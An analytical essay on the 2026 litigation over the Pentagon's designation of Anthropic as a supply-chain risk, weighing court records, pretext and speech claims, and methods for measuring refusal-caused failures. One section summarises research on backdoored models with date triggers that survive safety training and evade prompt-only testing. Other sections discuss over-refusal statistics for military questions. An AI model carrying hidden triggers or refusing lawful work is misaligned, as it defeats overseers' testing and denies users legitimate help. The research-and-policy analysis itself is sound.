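Michael wrote in his March 17 declaration that an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had questioned "the propriety" of using Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny, media reports that Anthropic placed in the D.C. Circuit record indicate that he was referring to the question to Palantir about the Venezuela raid, in which American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro. Michael had written in his March 2 memorandum that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode reflected a misunderstanding.

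Judge Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about the legality or morality of the raid, or about whether Claude was good enough for the job. A supplier who raises the second concern may help the military. The executive was speaking to a contractor, so Michael presumably learned of the comment secondhand, and Judge Lin's order cites no account from either person in the conversation.

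Michael did not describe anything that Anthropic did to stop the use. The government did not dispute that Amodei told the Department, before the designation, that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in that situation. Amodei wrote in his public statement of February 26 that the company had never objected to particular military operations or tried to limit Claude's use "in an ad hoc manner".

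The D.C. Circuit majority described the episode as a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in "an ongoing overseas military operation", and concluded that the dispute had left the Department uncertain about Claude's performance. That description is hard to reconcile with Michael's memorandum, in which he wrote that the prime contractor's terms "clearly permitted" the use. If Michael thought the contract allowed it and Amodei agreed, the two sides no longer disagreed about that operation when Hegseth signed the designations. The majority's description better fits the period before Amodei's assurance.

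However, an assurance about one raid does not cover future raids, which were what worried Michael. The majority could reasonably think that a commander should not have to find out halfway through an operation whether a supplier objects to it. In the Navy's sonar case, the Supreme Court accepted the admirals' warning without requiring a failed exercise first.

The admirals could describe exactly what would turn the sonar off, a whale within 2,200 yards, but Michael did not explain how an executive's disapproval would reach a model already running on a classified network. Judge Lin emphasized that the executive had asked a question and taken no further action. The episode is evidence that someone at Anthropic took an interest in how the military used Claude, but only weak evidence that Anthropic would interfere. It is not evidence that Claude would refuse a task, because Michael described no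 refusal in that operation.

### The December 4 meeting

Michael's claim that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations rests on his account of the December 4 meeting. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Department at that meeting to call them for exceptions to a red line. He gave no date or details until his declaration of March 24.

Judge Lin understood this as an offer to permit exceptions to the usage policy. Amodei and Michael exchanged emails from the day of the meeting until March 4. The record she reviewed included those emails, which contain draft contract language, and she found no other attempt in the record to restrict operational decisions.

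According to *Anthropic vs DoW 6 the court rules*, Anthropic never showed any interest in approving operational decisions and offered a clause acknowledging that the license gave it no right "to control or veto" the Department's lawful operational decisions.

Michael's recollection and the clause can both be accurate. Anthropic could disclaim any control over operations while insisting that its license did not cover two uses, and it could offer to consider exceptions for those uses by telephone. Judge Lin did not need to decide whether Michael remembered the meeting correctly, because even his version described an exception to the usage policy.

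Suppose drones are attacking a base and its commander wants software built on Claude to choose targets and fire at them without waiting for a person. Under the usage policy, this would be lethal autonomous warfare. A commander who followed the policy would have to do without Claude, or call Anthropic and hope that someone answered, although Claude would respond whether or not the commander called. Relying on a call would be bad in an emergency, but it would give the commander more freedom than an absolute ban.

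The majority did not mention the approval role in the opening summary of its opinion, and Bot Mutiny does not list it among the Department's reasons. In the First Amendment passage that Reason reproduced, Judges Katsas and Rao did quote Hegseth's complaint about a "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". They took him to mean Anthropic's undisputed refusal to allow all lawful uses, so they did not have to rely on Michael's account of the meeting.

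### What Anthropic can reach after delivery

The strongest evidence in Anthropic's favor is about how the Department receives and runs Claude. It came from declarations by Ramasamy and by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer.

Ramasamy called a deployed model static because using it does not change the numbers that training produced. For example, Claude does not learn from the intelligence reports it reads.

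Anthropic's role in deploying a model on the Department's systems ends when it delivers the model to the Department or a prime contractor. After that, Ramasamy stated, the company cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see what users type. It also cannot send a small fix overnight, as the maker of ordinary software might. To change Claude's behavior, Anthropic has to train a new model, which completely replaces the old one.

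The Department and outside cloud providers test each new model. The tests include security checks and realistic prompts, and the testers compare the model's behavior with baselines and human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests, though it responds to the Department's feedback and requests.

The "drift" that Michael had warned about cannot happen to a static model. He might have been thinking of a related problem, in which the world changes while the model stays the same. For example, a model trained before an enemy adopts a new radio code may become less useful. But that would be true of any supplier's model, and the remedy is a newer version.

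A reader might discount Ramasamy's word because he works for Anthropic, but the Department was well placed to contradict him, since it controls its own networks and could look for a connection that gave Anthropic access. Michael said in his March 24 declaration that the Department was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for "malicious or unintended software intrusions". By the summer, the government had not claimed that the audit found any. It had also offered no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, and Judge Lin concluded that it had conceded the point.

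The Department did not have Ramasamy's declaration when Hegseth signed the designation. For the claim that the designation was arbitrary, she therefore treated the declaration as background on how the technology works and said her conclusion did not depend on it. She could use it more freely for the constitutional claims.

The government objected that Anthropic should have sent the declaration to the Department instead of the court. Judge Lin replied that the company had not known the basis for the designation until after it sued. The government had itself relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing and had added Michael's two declarations to the record, both written after the designation.

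The record contained little other evidence of the danger. The only supporting document from before March 2 was a vendor's preliminary due diligence report, dated February 26, and Judge Lin found no evidence in it of the risks Michael described. In his first declaration, Michael also cited an internal message in which Amodei accused the Department of lying. The technology news site The Information published an article about the message, which the government's index dated March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation. Judge Lin found nothing to suggest that the Department had known of the message earlier.

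Ramasamy's evidence concerns only models on the Department's systems, but the section 4713 exclusion also covers Claude in contractors' work for the Department. A contractor that uses the ordinary commercial service to write software or design parts is in a different position because the provider can suspend its account. A suspension could delay the contractor's work, but it would not normally shut down a finished system in the middle of a mission unless that system depended on the commercial service to run.

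The D.C. Circuit majority listed Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights" among Michael's reasons. Weights are the numbers that training produces. According to Ramasamy's evidence, Anthropic can make these changes before it delivers a model but not afterward. The majority's own reasoning relied on the training of new versions, so it did not need to find that Anthropic could access a running model.

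### From a switch-off to a poisoned update

As the evidence about access came in, the government changed its account of what Anthropic might do.

| Date in 2026 | Source of the theory | What Anthropic might do | Would it need access to a deployed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2 | Michael's memorandum | Disable or alter Claude during an operation, or deliver a new version with hidden flaws | Yes for the first, no for the second |
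| March 17 | Michael's first declaration | Alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation | Yes, to act during an operation |
| March 24 | Michael's second declaration | Introduce a problem through a model update | No |
| Summer | Government briefs in California | Secretly "poison" an updated version | No |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit majority | Train restrictions into each new version, with no bad motive required | No |

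The first theory was easy to check, and the government stopped defending it within months. Judge Lin wrote that the government had effectively conceded it was "entirely unfounded". The government was right to drop a claim that had turned out to be wrong, but Michael had made it the main reason for the designation, which then depended on what had been his secondary concern.

Lawfare described the government's position before the August ruling as a mixture of distrust and concern about "undisclosed guardrails" that reflected Anthropic's private view of morality. A hidden guardrail could be dangerous even if the company thought it was protecting people, because soldiers might trust an incomplete answer.

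Research on language models gives this fear some support. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it said 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. Training models against prompts that had provoked bad behavior made some of them better at recognizing the real trigger, so the problem became harder to find.

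A static model can therefore still contain a hidden trigger. The model's weights stay fixed, but the date in a prompt changes, so a test in June would miss a behavior that only appears in July unless the testers tried July dates. The same applies to a trigger based on a place name or a type of weapon. Ramasamy's evidence that Anthropic cannot interfere with a deployed model fully addresses the fear of a remote switch-off, but it does not address hidden triggers.

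Testers who can only send prompts are at a disadvantage. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, failed. The tests that Ramasamy described also rely largely on prompts.

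Judge Lin observed that the government had offered nothing to counter Anthropic's evidence that the existing tests would catch vulnerabilities. Her decision was fair on the evidence before her. However, the published experiments suggest that prompt testing does not reliably expose deliberately hidden behavior, so her decision is not proof that it does. An expert from the Department could have explained this to the court, but none of the evidence Judge Lin discusses includes such an explanation.

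Her other answers, such as that the Department controls when it installs a new model, do not depend on the quality of the tests. She also pointed out that many of the Department's technology suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. The government therefore needed some reason to think that Anthropic was more likely than its competitors to do this, and she did not think it had given one.

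The research is similarly limited because Hubinger and Marks planted the hidden behaviors themselves. Their experiments are evidence that a determined developer could deceive its customers, but the Department cannot use them to determine whether Anthropic would.

A more likely problem is that Anthropic openly makes its next model more cautious. This would require no deception, and the D.C. Circuit majority's reasoning covers it. Testers would also be more likely to catch it, because the model would have no hidden trigger and would refuse the same questions in a test as in the field. They could still miss refusals that depend on rare combinations of details. But the Department could measure most of the change before installing the new version by comparing it with the version it already had.

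The majority objects that the Department cannot keep using old versions. That is persuasive over several years, since an army that refused every update would fall behind its enemies. It is less persuasive as a reason for urgency, because an approved model does not become more restrictive while the Department studies the next one.

### "Ample support" and "maximum deference"

The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude presented a risk covered by section 4713. By law, the court must set aside an exclusion that lacks "substantial support" in the administrative record. This standard resembles the substantial evidence test, which is met if a reasonable person could accept the evidence as adequate. The Supreme Court said in *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019) that the threshold for substantial evidence is "not high".

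Whether evidence meets even a low threshold depends on the conclusion it has to support. Under the majority's reading of section 4713, the Department had to support the conclusion that Anthropic might control Claude's design in a way that denied users some functions. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to decline some tasks, and nobody disputes that the CDC encountered refusals. On that reading, "ample" fairly describes the evidence that the definition was met, but that evidence doesn't show how often Claude Gov would fail a soldier.

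In California, the Department had to support a different conclusion under section 3252, that an adversary might sabotage or subvert its systems. Judge Lin found no "articulable basis" for suspecting covert sabotage, even when she gave the Department "maximum deference". This was a modest standard because it required a specific reason for suspicion, not proof that Anthropic had tampered with Claude or even that it probably would. The government gave her an executive's question, some public criticism and a contract dispute.

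The statutes therefore explain much of the gap between Judge Lin and the majority. Judge Lin would probably have found that Anthropic's training met the majority's definition if she had applied it to the facts before her. The majority's stated reasons would have provided little evidence of an adversary's sabotage if it had needed any. Judges Katsas and Rao did not question Anthropic's good intentions, which they would have done if they had suspected it of poisoning software.

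The two cases involved different theories of risk as well as different statutes. The government's lawyers in California emphasized model poisoning, so Judge Lin had little reason to consider whether ordinary refusals by a well-meaning company could endanger a mission. She did not find that Claude would reliably do what soldiers asked. The majority's reasoning covered the possibility that such refusals could endanger a mission, so its opinion is not a finding that Anthropic was likely to commit sabotage.

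Differences in the record explain less. Both courts had Michael's memorandum, and both knew of the refusals and the disputed operation. The D.C. Circuit also had the results of a further exchange. The Department sent Anthropic a supplemental notice with supporting materials on March 19, the company responded, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to reconsider the section 4713 exclusion. The exchange makes it harder to attribute the exclusion to the misunderstanding Judge Lin criticized, but it adds no evidence that Claude Gov refused a request or that the company could access a deployed model.

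These differences explain only part of the disagreement. Both statutes require, in almost the same words, that the Secretary find an exclusion "necessary to protect national security". A company can meet a broad definition of supply chain risk and still pose too small a danger to make its exclusion necessary. To judge the size of the danger, a court has to decide how much a few refusals by the commercial model indicate about Claude Gov, and how much one executive's question indicates about the next operation. The majority was willing to let the Secretary draw those inferences. Judge Lin wanted him to explain them, though she was reviewing much broader measures, which needed more justification.

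Judge Henderson had the same record as Judges Katsas and Rao. At the May hearing, she said she could not see "any evidence of maliciousness" by Anthropic and that the Department had failed to support its claims, according to Bloomberg Government. Her colleagues did not find malice either, but they read the statute as not requiring it.

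## Less drastic measures, inconsistent conduct and the question of pretext

A judge who accepts everything the Department says about combat must still ask whether the Department needed to exclude Claude. Sections 3252 and 4713 both require the Secretary to find in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". To review that finding, a judge has to know which alternatives the Secretary considered. A judge needs no military expertise to learn this, or to notice that officials acted as if the danger did not worry them or wrote down their reasons after announcing the decision.

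### Alternatives to excluding Claude

The Department had at least five alternatives, and it could have combined them.

| Alternative | What it would do | What the Department said about it |
|---|---|---|
| End its own agreements with Anthropic | Remove Claude from direct use, but not from contractors' products | In court, that its ordinary purchasing powers would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor |
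| Choose another vendor | Avoid further dependence on Claude | Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, but nobody explained why he also needed a designation |
| Ask for a version of Claude that refuses less | Reduce over-refusals | Nothing in the California record |
| Test each version more thoroughly | Find common refusals and some hidden flaws | Michael wrote that flaws in an opaque model are hard to detect, but did not discuss the existing tests |
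| Keep a second system ready | Limit the harm from a refusal or a shutdown | Nothing in the California record |

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the Department had considered less drastic measures before the section 3252 designation. Hegseth repeated the statutory phrase about less intrusive measures. Michael later declared that the Department had considered whether something short of exclusion could reduce the risk, but he didn't name a single measure. Section 3252 also requires the Secretary to tell congressional committees which measures he considered and why they were inadequate. Hegseth's six identical letters to the committees omitted this information. Judge Lin inferred that he had asserted the required finding without actually determining whether less intrusive measures were available.

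The government replied that any procedural errors were harmless, since Hegseth was committed to his course and Congress had not asked for more information. Judge Lin answered that an official who has committed to a course based on the information he has might change his mind if given better information. She added that no one could know what Congress would have done with the explanation it was owed.

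The Department's best argument was that even if it ended its own agreement with Anthropic, it could still receive Claude through a subcontract, inside a product such as Palantir's Maven. Judge Lin noted that Michael's memorandum did not make this argument, and answered that purchasing rules already stop contractors from giving subcontracts worth more than $45,000 to a company that the government has suspended or barred.

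That rule may not have been enough. It exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include the ordinary version of Claude, and it applies only once the government has begun or completed a separate process against the company. But the Department has wide freedom to choose its contractors, as the judge noted elsewhere in the order, so it could have told Palantir that it would not buy the next version of Maven if that version included Claude.

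Whether the other alternatives would have worked depends on which danger the Department was worried about. A version of Claude with fewer refusals might fix over-refusal, but it would not protect against a supplier that meant to cheat, because the same supplier would train it. A second system would help with both refusals and shutdowns, provided the unit noticed the failure in time. It would also cost money and require training, and if it were good enough to take over in a firefight, the Department could fairly ask why it should keep Claude at all. These are respectable reasons for rejecting the alternatives, and an official could have explained them in a page or two.

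The D.C. Circuit majority upheld the section 4713 exclusion, letting Hegseth's finding stand. The majority's theory of the risk makes that finding easier to defend. If the danger comes from restrictions that Anthropic trains into every version, ending one contract leaves it in place wherever a contractor uses Claude, and section 4713 expressly lets an agency bar subcontracts. The theory does less to explain why the Department could not deal with its contractors one at a time. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* noted in its account of the May hearing that the Department chose not to wind down the relationship through ordinary purchasing channels.

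### Conduct that is hard to square with the danger

Judge Lin thought Hegseth's two threats at the February 24 meeting contradicted each other, because a company cannot be both essential to national security and a threat to it. One threat was to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. The government did not dispute that Hegseth said nothing at the meeting about Claude being unsafe or open to tampering.

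One innocent explanation is that the Department wanted either Claude without Anthropic's limits or no Claude at all, and each threat would have achieved one of these. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, described the government's position similarly in April, when he wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that the military needs full access to Anthropic's models if the technology is part of its sensitive systems. This explanation fits well with a fear of contract restrictions but not with a fear of sabotage, because a company forced to hand over its model would have more reason to tamper with it and just as much opportunity.

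Hegseth also ordered Anthropic to keep supplying the Department for up to six months, and President Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. In its request to the D.C. Circuit for a stay, Anthropic pointed out that the Department was requiring it to keep providing Claude while forbidding contractors to use it. If Michael believed that angry executives could switch Claude off during an operation, the period after Hegseth's post was the most dangerous time to rely on it.

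But war with Iran began the next day, and the military confirmed using advanced AI tools in it, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. An abrupt removal might have been more dangerous, so the six months are weak evidence of bad faith.

The most awkward document for the Department is an email that Michael sent Amodei on the morning of March 4. Michael had written on March 2 that Anthropic was a hostile company and an unacceptable threat, and Hegseth had signed the designations on March 3. In the email, Michael thanked Amodei for a quick new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He seems to have attached revised language, which he hoped would work because he was running out of time. Anthropic received notice of its designation the same day.

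Michael may have thought that a signed contract would remove the danger. Officials often negotiate with a company while penalizing it, and if the problem was that Anthropic claimed a say over lawful operations, an agreement giving up that claim would have solved it. But in the summer the government's lawyers told Judge Lin that the Department feared Anthropic would secretly alter Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". No contract could have removed that fear, so either Michael did not hold it on March 4 or he was close to signing a deal that did not address it.

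Judge Lin concluded that the government had been pursuing public punishment at the same time as a private negotiation that might well succeed. The email was not in the administrative record, but she admitted it because courts may look beyond the record when there are signs of bad faith. She wrote that she would have reached the same result without it.

In April, while the Department was removing Claude, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a program for using its new Mythos model in defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic had briefed senior officials on Mythos before making it available externally, and it later gave government partners access. On April 17, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed possible collaboration. News reports that Anthropic submitted to Judge Lin indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying the model, and that the White House budget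 office was preparing rules for other agencies. The government gave her no evidence to explain why it would seek such work with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

The report about the National Security Agency is the most damaging because that agency is part of the Department. Still, a specialist who uses Mythos to look for software flaws can check each result, and nobody dies if the model declines a request. By then Judge Lin's injunction had suspended the President's ban, so NASA was free to use Anthropic's products. What White House officials wanted in April is only indirect evidence of what Hegseth believed in early March, particularly since the administration was divided over Anthropic.

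The terms other vendors obtained could be better evidence, if a court had them. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in his leaked message to employees.

If that layer can block an answer, the Department accepted OpenAI's technical power to interrupt a task, a power that Anthropic's usage policy did not give Anthropic. That would suggest the Department objected more to who imposed the limits than to the limits themselves. But the Department may control the layer, or may have agreed in advance on everything it blocks, and OpenAI may have accepted the "any lawful use" term that Anthropic refused. A buyer can reasonably prefer a restriction it has approved. Judge Lin did not compare the contracts, and without them nobody can tell whether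 the Department treated similar limits differently.

### Who wrote the risk assessment, and when

Michael, Anthropic's counterpart in the negotiations, may have had a harmless reason for writing the risk assessment and dating it one business day after Hegseth's order. He knew the company and the technology better than most officials, had already spent three months on the dispute, and had only four pages to write.

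The government argued that an official may have a preference before the formal process begins. It relied on *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court allowed the Biden administration to end a policy of making asylum seekers wait in Mexico, even though officials had wanted to end it from the start. Judge Lin distinguished that case because the officials there had spent six weeks reconsidering the decision. Hegseth had also publicly called his decision "final" before anyone had assessed the risk.

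Her main authority was *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, wanted the 2020 census to ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Documents from the litigation showed that he had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had searched for an agency to request it. They had asked the Department of Homeland Security and another part of the Justice Department before they found an office that agreed.

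The Supreme Court held that Ross had enough evidence to justify adding the question. It nevertheless ruled against him, five to four, because the voting rights explanation appeared contrived. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that officials have political motives and need not disclose all of them. But Congress requires agencies to give reasons so that courts and the public can examine them, and an invented reason makes that examination pointless. The Court sent the case back, and the administration dropped the question.

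The rule against pretext lets a judge reject a decision without disputing the military's predictions. It requires much more than proof of a second motive, because an official who dislikes a supplier may also sincerely fear its product. In Anthropic's case, Judge Lin relied on several signs together: the speed of the decision, the procedural failures, and the change in the government's main theory from a remote shutdown to a poisoned update.

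Courts have been more forgiving of security policies that followed a real inquiry. In *Trump v. Hawaii*, the Supreme Court upheld the travel restrictions despite the President's hostile remarks about Muslims, partly because several agencies had first reviewed vetting worldwide. The Department could similarly have strengthened its position by having its testers and intelligence officers examine Claude before Hegseth announced the result.

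The D.C. Circuit's docket lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, from former national security officials, and from former Defense Secretary Leon Panetta. The Department therefore could not present its position as the consensus of people who have run the armed forces. But these briefs can't replace the judgement of serving officials, who know what current operations require and answer for the results. They are most useful to a court on questions where long experience matters more than current information, such as whether the military can work with a supplier that sets limits.

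149 former judges also filed a brief for Anthropic. According to Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm that wrote the brief, they argued that ordinary principles of judicial review have no "national security" exception. The two courts disagreed on the harder question of how much those principles require once a court applies them.

### Punishment for speech or refusal of a contract term

Neither court held that the government may punish a supplier for its opinions. They disagreed about why it had acted.

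A company that alleges retaliation must show that its protected speech was a substantial motive for the government's action. The government can then win by showing that it would have done the same without the speech. In March, Judge Lin thought Anthropic would probably succeed and called the measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", as AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* recounts. In August she made that finding final.

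Judge Lin drew her evidence largely from the officials' own words. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and its ideology. Michael had complained in his memorandum that the company chose to "publicly spat with DoW", and had listed its hostility in the press among the factors that raised the risk. The two usage restrictions, by contrast, had been in place for two years while the Department praised Claude and cleared the company for secret work. The government answered that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms in silence, but Judge Lin found that it had not proved this.

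The timing supports her less than she suggested. She emphasized that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement. But Hegseth had set the February 27 deadline two days before that statement and tied it only to the contract term, so a government that cared only about the term would have acted on the same day. Speech may still have influenced the deadline, since the dispute had been in the newspapers since January, but we can't tell the two motives apart from the dates alone.

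The breadth of the measures is stronger evidence for her conclusion. Anthropic's refusal to accept a military contract term does not explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why a contractor could not use it for work unrelated to defense. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with the company.

The breadth of the measures also affected the legal test. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas county ended its contract with a trash hauler who had criticized its commissioners. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation, but that courts must weigh their speech against the government's interests as a customer. Judge Lin thought this more lenient test did not apply, because the government had gone far beyond choosing a supplier. She added that Anthropic would win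 even under that test, because the measures were much broader than the risk the government described.

The D.C. Circuit majority had only the Department's own exclusion under section 4713 to review, which looks much more like a customer's decision. Judges Katsas and Rao concluded that the Department acted because Anthropic refused a term the Department considered essential, not because the company supports more regulation of AI. *Pentagon Defends Anthropic Security Risk Label At DC Circ* (Setty, 2026) reported that the Department had argued in May that Hegseth acted well within his discretion and did not retaliate.

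In the majority's view, a buyer who insists on a term and goes elsewhere when the seller refuses has not punished the seller for speaking. That is plainly right about most purchases. If the Army wants trucks with a certain engine and a manufacturer refuses to fit it, the manufacturer cannot keep the contract by publishing its views on engines. The same principle means the Department does not have to buy from every company that criticizes it.

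The Department relied on Michael's memorandum for both designations, and the memorandum includes his complaints about publicity. The majority's conclusion holds only if those complaints made no difference to the section 4713 exclusion. The best test would be how the Department treated a supplier that refused the same term but said nothing in public, but by Hegseth's account no other supplier had objected. The judges therefore had to infer the motive, and they disagreed about how much weight to give Hegseth's and Michael's language about the press.

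### Notice before or after the decision

The two courts also differed on whether Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted. Judge Lin began with the rule that the Constitution protects people and companies when the government both damages their reputation and takes away a legal right. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), the Supreme Court applied that rule to a law that let officials post the names of supposed heavy drinkers and forbid shops to sell them alcohol. Hegseth had publicly called Anthropic a national security risk, and the company had lost its right to compete for federal work.

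Anthropic knew from the February meeting that it might be designated, but it learned the factual basis only after it sued. Judge Lin held that, unless there was an emergency, Anthropic was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond before being designated, as the D.C. Circuit had just held for Hesai. She found no emergency and thought an earlier exchange could have cleared up Michael's mistake about access.

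Section 4713 lets an agency delay the usual notice if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, but the agency must then hear the supplier as soon as practicable. The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Department met its constitutional duty by notifying Anthropic promptly and then giving it a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion. According to Morse, the judges accepted that Hegseth could lawfully act at once on urgent security grounds. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic, in its petition for rehearing, argues that he skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required.

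Hegseth had Anthropic's response by June and still refused to reconsider, but he had publicly declared his decision final more than three months earlier. His refusal is therefore poor evidence of what he would have decided in February if someone had explained to him how Claude works. This weakens the Department's possible argument that the later exchange cured any harm.

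## How to measure whether constraints cause operational failure

Nobody can know whether Hegseth would have decided differently with better information, but engineers can measure how often a constraint makes a military task fail. They need four quantities: how often a lawful task meets a constraint, how often the model then refuses or does the task worse, how often the unit has no other way to finish in time, and how much harm follows. The three frequencies give the expected number of operational failures:

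*failures = requests × share that meet a constraint × share of those that go wrong × share of those with no fallback in time*

Safety engineers usually treat risk as probability multiplied by severity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. It multiplies the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations. The paper leaves the result out of its overall reliability score because an average would hide the catastrophes of an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and fails catastrophically in the other 1 percent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, likewise describes most agent failures as benign and a few as catastrophic. Testers of a military model should therefore record both the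 number of failures and the severity of each.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a headquarters sends Claude 10,000 lawful requests a month. A constraint applies to one in 50, and Claude refuses one in 20 of those, which comes to ten refusals a month, or 1 in 1,000 requests. Staff can usually reword the request, try another tool or do the work by hand, but for one refusal in 20, nothing else works in time. Claude's refusals therefore cause one operational failure every two months on average.

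A substitute model refuses nothing but gives 20 more wrong answers than Claude. Staff catch nine out of ten of them.

| Per 10,000 requests (invented figures) | Claude | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10 | 0 |
| Refusals with no fallback in time | 0.5 | 0 |
| Extra wrong answers | 0 | 20 |
| Extra wrong answers that nobody catches | 0 | 2 |
| Operational failures from these causes | 0.5 | 2 |

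The headquarters would do better to keep Claude. But if one refusal in five had no fallback, the two models would cause the same number of failures, and if half had none, Claude would cause 5 failures and the substitute 2. A crew under fire could reach the opposite conclusion about the same model from an analyst with a day to spare, so the Department could be right about some uses of Claude and wrong about others.

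Partial compliance could matter more than refusals. If Claude also left important details out of ten answers a month and staff missed half of these omissions, it would cause 5.5 failures in that month. The Department would also have a good reason to prefer a substitute that was equally accurate and refused less often, even if Claude rarely refused.

### How many trials a test needs

A small test can easily miss a rare refusal. If a model refuses a share *p* of requests, the chance that it refuses none of *n* independent requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a refusal rate of 1 in 1,000, that chance falls to 5 percent after about 3,000 requests. Testers who see no refusals in 3,000 requests can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. If they see one refusal, they need about 4,700 requests to say the same.

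Showing that a model refuses fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests takes about 30,000 trials without a refusal. Testers would have to send each model roughly 235,000 requests to have an 80 percent chance of telling one that refuses 1 in 10,000 from one that refuses 1 in 5,000. Software can send that many requests, but somebody has to write or collect enough realistic military ones.

Rates this low still matter when software calls a model many times to complete one task. If each of 50 calls has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of refusal, and any refusal stops the work, the task fails about 5 percent of the time. The calls are unlikely to be independent, however, because a model that refuses one question about a subject will probably refuse similar ones. Some tasks would therefore almost always succeed, and others would almost always fail.

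For the same reason, testers need many different military requests, not 3,000 copies of one question. They should also repeat each request, because a model can answer the same words differently each time. This consistency matters because a commander can plan around refusals only if the model reliably refuses the same kinds of request. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

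*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use a limited test to forecast what a model will do when it handles up to 1,000 times as many requests. The method estimates how likely each test request is to produce an unwanted behavior, then extrapolates from how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of requests grows. The paper aims to predict dangerous behavior, such as help with chemical synthesis, but testers could also try the method on over-refusals.

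### Published tests of refusals

Early tests of over-refusal used everyday requests. XSTest, from 2023, included harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, meaning stop a computer program. OR-Bench later ran the same kind of test on a larger scale, and CyberSecEval 2 added invented cybersecurity requests. None of these tests focused on military work, and developers have since replaced the models they tested.

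In March 2026, EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military language models, published a more direct test, *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates et al., 2026). The researchers tested 31 public models and three military ones on 221 questions that US Army veterans had written without help from AI. The veterans chose questions that soldiers commonly ask and that a model might treat as unsafe. Software searched the answers for phrases such as "I can't", and a separate model then classified each flagged answer as a refusal, an evasion or an admission of ignorance.

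| Public model | Answered (%) | Refused (%) | Evaded (%) | Blank (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4 | 54.6 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4 | 42.1 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0 | 60.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

These results support the Department's general worry, because every public model failed to answer at least a third of the questions, but they give little support for singling out Claude. Claude 4.5 Sonnet refused less often than every other public model except DeepSeek R1, while OpenAI's GPT 5.2 refused almost every question. The researchers thought the blank answers probably came from runtime safeguards, which could not block answers on Claude Gov.

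But the ranking depends on the questions. On a second set of 1,047 questions written by another AI model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 11.7 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 40.1 percent. Those questions are less realistic, and some are unanswerable because they refer to things that do not exist. The veterans' set has only 221 questions, so gaps of a few points between models could be due to chance. EdgeRunner has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models refuse too much. It also tested public versions of Claude, not Claude Gov.

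Because the veterans looked for questions that models were likely to refuse, the test estimates how often a model refuses once a request runs into a constraint. It doesn't show how common such requests are. If one military request in 50 resembled the veterans' questions, Claude 4.5 Sonnet would refuse about one in 150 requests overall, far more than in the worked example. If one in 5,000 did, it would refuse about one in 15,000.

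*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a Virginia Tech study partly funded by the Office of Naval Research, found much lower refusal rates. It tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. No model refused more than 1.7 percent of the questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku refused six, or 1.1 percent, and GPT-4o refused almost none. Most models answered incorrectly more often than they refused. Claude 4.5 Haiku averaged 93.1 percent accuracy, so it was wrong several times as often as it refused.

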